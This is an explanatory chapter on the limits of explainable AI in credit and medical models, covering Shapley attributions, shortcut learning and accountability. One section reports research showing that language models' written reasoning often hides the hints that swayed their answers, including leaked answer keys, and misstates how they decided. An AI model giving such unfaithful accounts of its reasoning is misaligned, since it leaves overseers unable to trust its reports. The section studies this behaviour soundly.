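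The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, including the empty set. *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are switched on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*. For a missed payment, the formula gives

(1/3 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0.30) + (1/6 × 0.20) + (1/3 × 0.30) = 0.25.

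Tom's three values add up to 0.45, exactly the gap between his risk and the starting risk. LIME doesn't guarantee this. An input's Shapley value also can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. According to Hall, no other way of dividing the total has both properties.

The values depend on the starting point. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average risk is 0.30. Measured from that average, Tom's missed payment adds 0.1375, his debt 0.0875 and his postcode 0.025. The order is the same as before, but a reviewer who expected a missed payment to add "at least 0.20" would now fail the model, having passed it with the earlier starting point.

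The calculation also gets harder as a model uses more inputs. Three inputs form only eight sets, but twenty form more than a million, so programs usually approximate the values or use shortcuts that work only for decision trees. Programs also need a way to "switch off" an input like income, which everyone has. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, explain that programs usually fill in values drawn from other people. If the inputs are correlated, this creates unrealistic combinations of values, just as partial dependence does.

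### Comparing the result with expectations

Hall ranked the inputs to his credit-card model by their Shapley values. The top three were the latest repayment status, the credit limit and the latest bill, which he thought matched "reasonable expectations and basic domain knowledge". But he also wrote that a real lender would be unlikely to use the credit limit because it could leak the outcome to the model, presumably because the card company sets the limit partly by judging the risk of default. So the ranking matched a loose expectation even though it included an input that a lender might have ruled out in advance.

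A stricter comparison has four steps:

1. Before anyone sees an explanation, people who know the subject write down which way each input should push the output, roughly which inputs should matter most, and which ones the model must not use.
2. The reviewer settles the starting point and computes the explanations, preferably with more than one method.
3. The reviewer lists every mismatch.
4. For each mismatch, the reviewer asks whether the model, the data, the explanation or the expectation is wrong.

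For the emergency-loan model, the result might look like this:

| Input | Written expectation | Tom's Shapley value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Raises risk, matters most | +0.25 | Pass |
| High debt | Raises risk, matters second | +0.15 | Pass |
| Postcode group | Must not affect risk | +0.05 | Fail |

The reviewer now has to explain the failure. The explanation itself is fine, because in the table of risks the postcode group adds 0.05 whatever the other inputs are. The data may be out of date, for example if a new employer has moved into Clara's postcode.

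The experts may also have been wrong, and the postcode may really predict default. If they had forecast that it wouldn't matter, evidence that it does should change their minds. That evidence doesn't count against a ban on using postcodes, because a bank may decide not to use an input that predicts default well if it also carries information about ethnicity. It therefore helps to record next to each expectation whether it is a forecast or a ban.

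The postcode has the smallest of the three values, but without it Tom's risk would be 0.50 and the bank would lend to him. A reviewer who looked only at the top of the list would miss this.

Sometimes the explanation is wrong rather than the model, and a second explanation method can help to tell which. In Hall's simulation, some of the inputs were noise. For the case with a high prediction, LIME gave one noise input the largest share of any input, but that input's Shapley value was small. Hall took this as a sign that LIME's linear approximation was probably at fault. For the case with a mid-range prediction, both methods gave the same noise input a fairly large share, so he concluded that the model was probably relying on it too much. Agreement between two methods is not conclusive, because they can share a flaw.

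Experts' expectations about the order of inputs should be rough, as step 1 suggests. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model on data from 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index third of the ten inputs in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. When several inputs carry much of the same information, a model can use one and make little use of the rest. So a low rank for an input that doctors consider important may mean only that the model used a related input instead.

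### Faults that the comparison has caught

The best-known case, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) But the researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

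Doctors would expect pneumonia patients with asthma to die more often than other patients, but in the data they died less often. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was effective enough to cause the difference. If a hospital had used the rule that asthma lowers risk to decide whom to admit, it might have sent these patients home.

It is hard to say which of the four things was wrong in this case. The rule was part of the model, so no separate explanation could have misdescribed it. The data recorded true outcomes, and the doctors were right about asthma. But the model predicted the risk to patients who received the usual care, and the hospitals needed to know the risk without it. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone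 uses it to decide on treatment. So the experts in step 1 should also write down what the model is for.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing about asthma. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they had no good way to find out what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but could be corrected by changing one weight.

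Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up the values from a separate curve for each input, and included a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and people could still read its curves.

The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these other patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers would remove or redraw those terms if further investigation confirmed this. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The dataset contained no heart rates in that range, apparently because the hospitals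 had recorded normal ones as zero.

This case also shows a danger in building expectations into a model. Hall constrained his credit-card model so that predicted risk could move in only one direction as each input increased, which meant the model was bound to pass a check on those directions. But he took the directions from correlations in the data. The same procedure would have forced a model of the pneumonia data to treat asthma as protective. If modellers impose directions, they should get them from people who know the subject.

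In the pneumonia study, people found the fault by reading a model directly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could also find a fault from a post-hoc explanation. They trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the model, saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, and answered the questions again.

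| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the test was fairly easy. Both mistakes pointed to snow, nearly half of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation, and everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Also, no comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a little of the improvement may have come from being asked again.

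In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning to compare the newsgroup model with a version trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words. The cleaned-up version scored lower than the original on held-back messages (88.6 percent against 94) but higher on web pages from elsewhere (69.0 percent against 57.3). Most workers who saw explanations picked the cleaned-up version, whereas the scores on held-back messages alone would have favoured the original. The expectations needed for this kind of check can therefore come from basic knowledge of the subject.

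Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the training data often came from two sources, one with only infected patients and one with only uninfected patients, so a model could score well by recognising an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar models on 408 X-rays of infected patients from publications and websites and more than 112,000 other X-rays from one American hospital. When they tested the models on X-rays from Spain, predictive performance fell by half.

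DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps to see which parts of the images the models used. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. But they often marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, and they also marked the edges of the image. Radiologists don't look for COVID-19 in either place. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the letters between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the models' outputs in the expected direction and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

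The test on Spanish X-rays exposed only part of the problem. The maps also gave evidence that the models used the patient's position, which the test could not reveal because this shortcut also worked on the Spanish images. Someone who tested the models only on images from new hospitals would have counted that part of their performance as genuine.

### Faults that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they made any maps, and Ribeiro and colleagues had planted theirs. A reviewer in a hospital or bank may have no reason to suspect one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the shortcut isn't already suspected.

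Researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. For some models, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes, or blurring the background. They counted a model as faulty if making the same alteration to an ordinary image changed the model's answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every alteration and class.

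When the images contained the tag, feature attributions pointed to it for the faulty models, but often for the sound models too. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each attribution resembled an ideal one in which only the tag mattered. For dog breeds, the four methods they tested scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on faulty models and between 0.73 and 0.81 on sound ones. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

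A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where no attribution can highlight it. On these images, three of the four methods did produce different attributions for faulty and sound models, with similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42. But this is little help to a reviewer who has no sound version of the model to compare with.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person judged whether to recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned half the groups about possible false clues and told the others nothing. Some people saw feature attributions. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or a measure of how much the model relied on particular concepts, such as stripes. A control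 group saw only the predictions. These were the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reliance on concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and saw the measure of concepts tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations was effective against faults that people didn't know about. That is right if the aim is to stop a bad model, but the table shows that some explanations affected ratings even without a warning. People who saw feature attributions or concepts rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The influential training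 images seem to have made people doubtful about both models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It offers a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown false clues, which allows comparisons between all types of explanation. According to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for this purpose. Even so, a human reviewer might overlook a clue that a measurement can find in an explanation.

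Faults similar to the background blur also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined several collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, the images of infected patients differed from the others in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. A map that marks regions of an image is poorly suited to showing that a model relies on overall sharpness, for the same reason that LIME can't explain the sepia photographs. The researchers found the problem by using models that each detected one kind of shortcut and testing whether those models could tell the two groups apart. Krishnan would favour this sort of direct test, but it works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

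Unlike in the other cases, no one in the pneumonia study seems to have suspected a problem with asthma until the rule appeared. The rule was written in words, so a doctor could immediately recognise that it was wrong. A reviewer has much less to disagree with when the explanation is a highlighted patch of an X-ray.

### Reviewers who explain the surprise away

A reviewer may also see a strange result and find a reason to accept it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalized additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP on an ensemble of decision trees. Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average.

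One of the problems should have been easy to see, because the researchers had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the predictions jump at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another participant was satisfied after running several tests that agreed with SHAP about age, but the tests were bound to agree because they used the same altered data. On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

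Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice a suspicion. Only 5.6 percent of all participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Many made up stories to fit what they saw. One person who saw the correct charts thought it made sense that the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people, because they were more likely to have inherited assets.

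These stories are a good argument for writing expectations down first. Someone who has already written that income should rise smoothly with age will find it harder to accept a jump at 38. However, neither Kaur and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested whether written expectations help. The survey also tested data scientists on census data, a subject most people have no special knowledge of. Experienced lenders looking at a credit model might do better.

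Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants who used the additive model also read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and were more sceptical when the names were scrambled.

Writing expectations down can make a reviewer too easily satisfied when the model matches them. The credit-card model that relied too heavily on recent late payments would have passed a check on direction and order. Someone who looked at just a few of DeGrave and colleagues' maps might have seen the lungs marked and stopped there. A pass shows that the model matches what the experts wrote down, and it is weak evidence about anything else.

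Experts can also be wrong. When radical mastectomy was standard, a surgeon would have rejected a model that found no benefit in removing more tissue. The asthma rule was dangerous as a guide to admission, but it also revealed that intensive care was working very well for those patients. If the researchers had deleted the rule as nonsense, they might have missed this.

Reviewers should investigate a mismatch between an explanation and what experts expect before anyone repairs the model. According to Caruana's slides, when a curve jumps at a round number, the cause is almost always human behaviour or policy. In the pneumonia data, the useful question was how hospitals treated people with asthma, and people who knew how hospitals worked answered it. For Tom's postcode, the bank could begin by checking whether people there still default more often than similar borrowers elsewhere. If they do,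 it would then have to decide whether it is willing to use the postcode.

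## Can the explanation itself be trusted?

A reviewer could check the explanation of Tom's refusal against the full table of risks. Nobody can do this for the 500 trees that assessed Clara, so a loan officer who reads "+3 for postcode" has to trust the program that computed the number as well as the model.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that wherever people need a post-hoc explanation, either it is unfaithful to the original model or nobody knows how faithful it is. If it matched the model completely, people could read the explanation and the model would no longer be opaque. This claim is too strong for explanations of single decisions. "Without the postcode, Tom would have got the loan" can be entirely accurate and still leave the rest of the model opaque. But people do often use explanations whose faithfulness nobody has tested.

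### Testing faithfulness

The most direct way to test whether an explanation is faithful to what produced the output is to delete the inputs that it marks as important and see what happens. Tom's Shapley values were 0.25 for his missed payment, 0.15 for his debts and 0.05 for his postcode. Switching off each input by itself lowers his risk by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. The order matches, so the explanation passes. (The three drops add up to more than 0.45 because the missed payment and the debts create some extra risk together, and deleting either one removes it.)

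Deleting inputs can also give the model data unlike any it was trained on. If researchers grey out part of a photograph, the grey square itself may change the output. A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this by deleting the inputs from all the data, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who use explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also means that the test measures the new model instead of the original. If two inputs carry the same information, the new model can use the remaining one and lose no accuracy, even if the original depended entirely on the deleted one.

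Another test is to replace the model's learned numbers with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't have depended on what the model had learned. Adebayo and others ran this test on saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Some popular kinds of map looked much the same before and after. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which look sensible whatever the model is doing. A map that does change depends on the model but may still misdescribe it.

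Researchers can also plant a known cause and check whether the explanation identifies it, as with the hospital tags in the bone X-rays. The test needs a sound model for comparison, because the attributions in that case often highlighted the tag in sound models too. It also evaluates a method on models that researchers built for the test, whereas in most real uses, as Krishna and colleagues note, nobody knows the true causes.

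Measures of faithfulness also need to be tested. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried several on two language models, one of which was more faithful by an outside criterion. One measure ranked the less faithful model higher.

### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give different attributions for the same output even if neither has a bug. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what to compare the case with and what it means for an input to be absent. They think asking which attribution is correct usually makes little sense until someone has settled these choices.

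The baseline, the case an applicant is compared with, can make an important input seem irrelevant. A model might use only the share of income spent on debts. People with no debts have no record of repaying anything, so the model puts their risk at 15 percent. The risk falls to 10 percent at a debt share of 20 percent, then climbs back to 15 percent at a debt share of 40 percent. If the baseline is someone with no debts, an applicant with a debt share of 40 percent gets an attribution of zero because the two risks are equal, even though he could lower his risk by paying off some of his debt.

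In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on attribution methods that have two properties, as SHAP does. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution must depend only on its own effect. For models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only such an attribution can't count on doing better than a random guess about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

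The theorem concerns the worst case, since it requires the user to be right about every model the bank might have. Attributions could still be informative about most of those models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. For example, to find out whether less debt would help Clara, the bank can lower her debt figure and run the model again.

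Correlated inputs cause further trouble. Suppose a bank has just two inputs, its own record of late payments and a credit bureau's record, and the two always agree. Half of all applicants have a late payment. Their risk is 50 percent, everyone else's is 10 percent, and the average is 30 percent. An applicant with a late payment is therefore 20 points above the average. Shapley values divide these points between the two records, but the division depends on which rule the model happened to learn and on how the program fills in a missing record:

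| What the model learned | Filled in at random: bank / bureau | Filled in to match: bank / bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the bank's record | +20 / 0 | +10 / +10 |
| Use only the bureau's record | 0 / +20 | +10 / +10 |
| Give both equal weight | +10 / +10 | +10 / +10 |
| As the first rule, but 90 percent if only the bank's record shows a late payment | +30 / −10 | +10 / +10 |

All four rules give the same risk for every real applicant. When the program fills in a missing record from a random applicant, it often creates an applicant whose two records disagree. In the last row, the model's output for these invented applicants makes the late payment in the bureau's record seem to count in the real applicant's favour. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the same problem with two correlated inputs, where many of the invented cases lie in regions with little or no training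 data.

Filling in an unknown record to match the known one avoids creating impossible applicants. But it produces the same explanation for all four models, attributing ten points to the bureau record even for the first model, which ignores that record.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22. They also show that taking correlations into account makes the result depend on how many copies of an input the program counts. Suppose Tom's file records his missed payment twice, and knowing one copy counts as knowing both. By their formula, each copy gets about 0.12 and his debts get about 0.17, up from 0.15. This puts his debts at the top of the list, though nothing about Tom or his predicted risk has changed.

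Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each approach suits a different purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and tried to lower each applicant's predicted risk by setting inputs to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The risk fell much further when the ranking came from the approach that ignores correlations. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the approach that respects correlations found more of the 40. This is good advice, since Clara wants to know about the bank's model and a biologist wants to know about the genes. But the approach that suits Clara, which ignores correlations, still relies on impossible applicants.

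Retraining can also change the credit each input gets, as the first two rows of the table suggest. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If retraining can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on debts, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, unless it declares a tie. They found unstable attributions in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. That is sensible for someone studying what predicts default, but the average may not describe the one model that refused Clara.

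Other recent work has found the same sensitivity. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found different SHAP attributions for different types of model that agreed in their predictions. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping age into bands caused large changes in SHAP attributions in up to 94 percent of cases without changing the predicted class. The grouping affected the size of the attributions more than which input ranked first.

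### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements between the explanations.

The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both explanations. If one explanation of Clara's refusal lists debt share, late payments and postcode, and another lists debt share, postcode and income, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

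For a neural network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For photographs, the results depended on what the methods scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, or almost none.

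Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. For example, one method may measure the effect of a tiny change, while another compares a case with the average. Disagreement does harm when readers don't know what each method measures, and the responses suggest that this is common even among specialists.

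*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but methods that agree can still both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey instead want researchers to report the choices behind each attribution, and offer a ten-item checklist. Neither remedy would stop someone from deliberately making an explanation misleading.

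### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that if an explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a judge or doctor can't tell which kind of case they are looking at. She also held that opaque models, which people accept because they believe them to be more accurate, often have no such advantage when each input means something by itself, like income or the number of past arrests. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

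The pneumonia study supports her view, since its model with readable curves was at least as accurate as a random forest. But logistic regression had done clearly worse than neural networks on the same problem, so how well a simple model compares with a complex one depends a lot on which simple model is available.

The main objection is that readable models are less accurate in some domains. Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks often outperform simpler models. In an X-ray, for example, a single pixel means almost nothing, and nobody has a short scorecard over pixels with accuracy comparable to a neural network's. Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger for Clara's bank than for a radiology department.

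People can also misread a readable rule. If a scorecard uses only the bank's own record of late payments, a loan officer may wrongly conclude that the bureau's record has nothing to do with risk. Rudin's proposal doesn't prevent such misreadings, but it removes the doubt about faithfulness, because anyone who questions a reading can check it against the rule the bank actually uses.

### Written rationales

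No one can replace a large language model with a scorecard, so people who want its reasons usually read what it writes. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for calling this text faithful:

- *Causal relevance.* Changing a step should be able to change the answer.
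- *Causal dependence.* The answer should actually result from the steps.
- *Completeness.* The text should disclose every important cause, though not every calculation.
- *Soundness.* The steps should follow good standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this one loosely, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. But the explanation it gave when asked how it had got the answer was the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

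Most tests of whether a model's written rationale is faithful add a cue to the prompt that can change the model's answer, then check whether the rationale mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their rationales did not mention the pattern and argued for whichever answer the models had chosen.

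Those models are obsolete and lacked the training in extended reasoning that later models received. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude's did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer, so a rationale's detail doesn't show that it is faithful.

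Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The measure was

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Hints influenced 10,276 answers, excluding those where the hint only reordered the options. Young classified these answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a keyword search looked for any mention of the hint, and three other models judged the unclear cases.

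| Hint | Claude's judgement | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

When Claude judged the answers, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with no strong relationship to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which compares ways of classifying these answers, recommends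 reporting a range instead of a single figure.

Young also found that a rough keyword count detected mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. A loan officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

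Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful rationales with incomplete ones, since any short text has to leave things out. They took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each one with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so those chains had affected the answers even though they omitted the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, sampling 16 responses from one of three models gave it a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention when hints were hidden in data tags or visual marks.

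This dispute is partly about words, because Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a rationale false. But an applicant normally gets one rationale, not sixteen, and if it leaves out the input that decided her case, it is inadequate whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

A different kind of test asks whether a rationale helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The score is

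(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contained some information about how the models decide.

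Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

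## How are explanations meant to make decisions accountable?

An explanation can make the bank accountable only if someone is able to act on it. If the bank gives Tom a faithful explanation of why it refused him and then ignores his reply, he is no better off.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The bank answers to several forums, including its own auditors, the regulator and the courts. Tom is a weak forum because, although he can ask questions and form a judgement, the only consequences he can impose alone are a complaint and the loss of his business.

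Explaining a decision and justifying it are different duties. Tom can learn from an attribution that his postcode added 0.05 to his predicted risk, but not why the bank thinks it is entitled to count his postcode. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should give more weight to justification than to technical explanation. That seems right for Tom's postcode, though a court can hardly ask the bank to justify using it until somebody discovers that the model uses it.

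### From a decision to a remedy

Suppose Tom never missed a payment. Another customer with the same name did, and the bank recorded it in Tom's file. An explanation is meant to help put this right in five steps:

1. *Decision.* The model predicts a risk of 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.52, and a loan officer signs the refusal.
2. *Stated reason.* The bank tells Tom that a missed payment counted against him.
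3. *Challenge.* Tom sends the bank statements showing that he paid on time.
4. *Correction.* The bank fixes his file and runs the model again, which now predicts 0.25.
5. *Remedy.* The bank offers him the loan. If he has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime, he may also want compensation. The bank should check whether it has mixed up other customers' files.

This works because the stated reason was a fact about Tom that he could check. It works less well when the facts are right but the rule is wrong. Suppose the postcode penalty is out of date because a large employer has moved into the district. Tom may know about the employer, but he has no reason to mention it unless the bank tells him that his postcode counted. Even then, one applicant's letter is weak evidence about a rule that affects thousands of people. An auditor with repayment records for the whole district could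 much more easily determine whether the penalty is still justified.

The people involved therefore need different kinds of explanation:

| Who | What they have to decide | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to challenge the refusal, and what to change before reapplying | The facts the bank used, the reasons that decided the case, and the changes that would reverse it |
| Loan officer | Whether to follow the model this time | An attribution for the case, and a warning if the model does badly on similar applicants |
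| Internal auditor | Whether the model's rule is sound | A global explanation, error counts, and a log of the cases where officers overruled the model |
| Regulator | Whether the bank is breaking the law across many decisions | The auditor's records, and access to the model to test what the bank says about it |
| Court | Whether this decision was lawful, and what the bank owes | The exact inputs and version of the model, and the bank's justification for using them |

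*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) looked at when the law already requires people to explain their decisions. It found that society usually asks for an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, when finding an error would do some good, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. A refused loan can easily meet all three conditions.

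Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that an AI system can meet the legal standard for explanation without anyone tracing its internal workings. They said a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases got different decisions or two different cases got the same one. Human decision-makers have to answer questions like these, but they don't have to explain how their neurons work. The paper also discussed statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees as alternative ways to hold AI to account.

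### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

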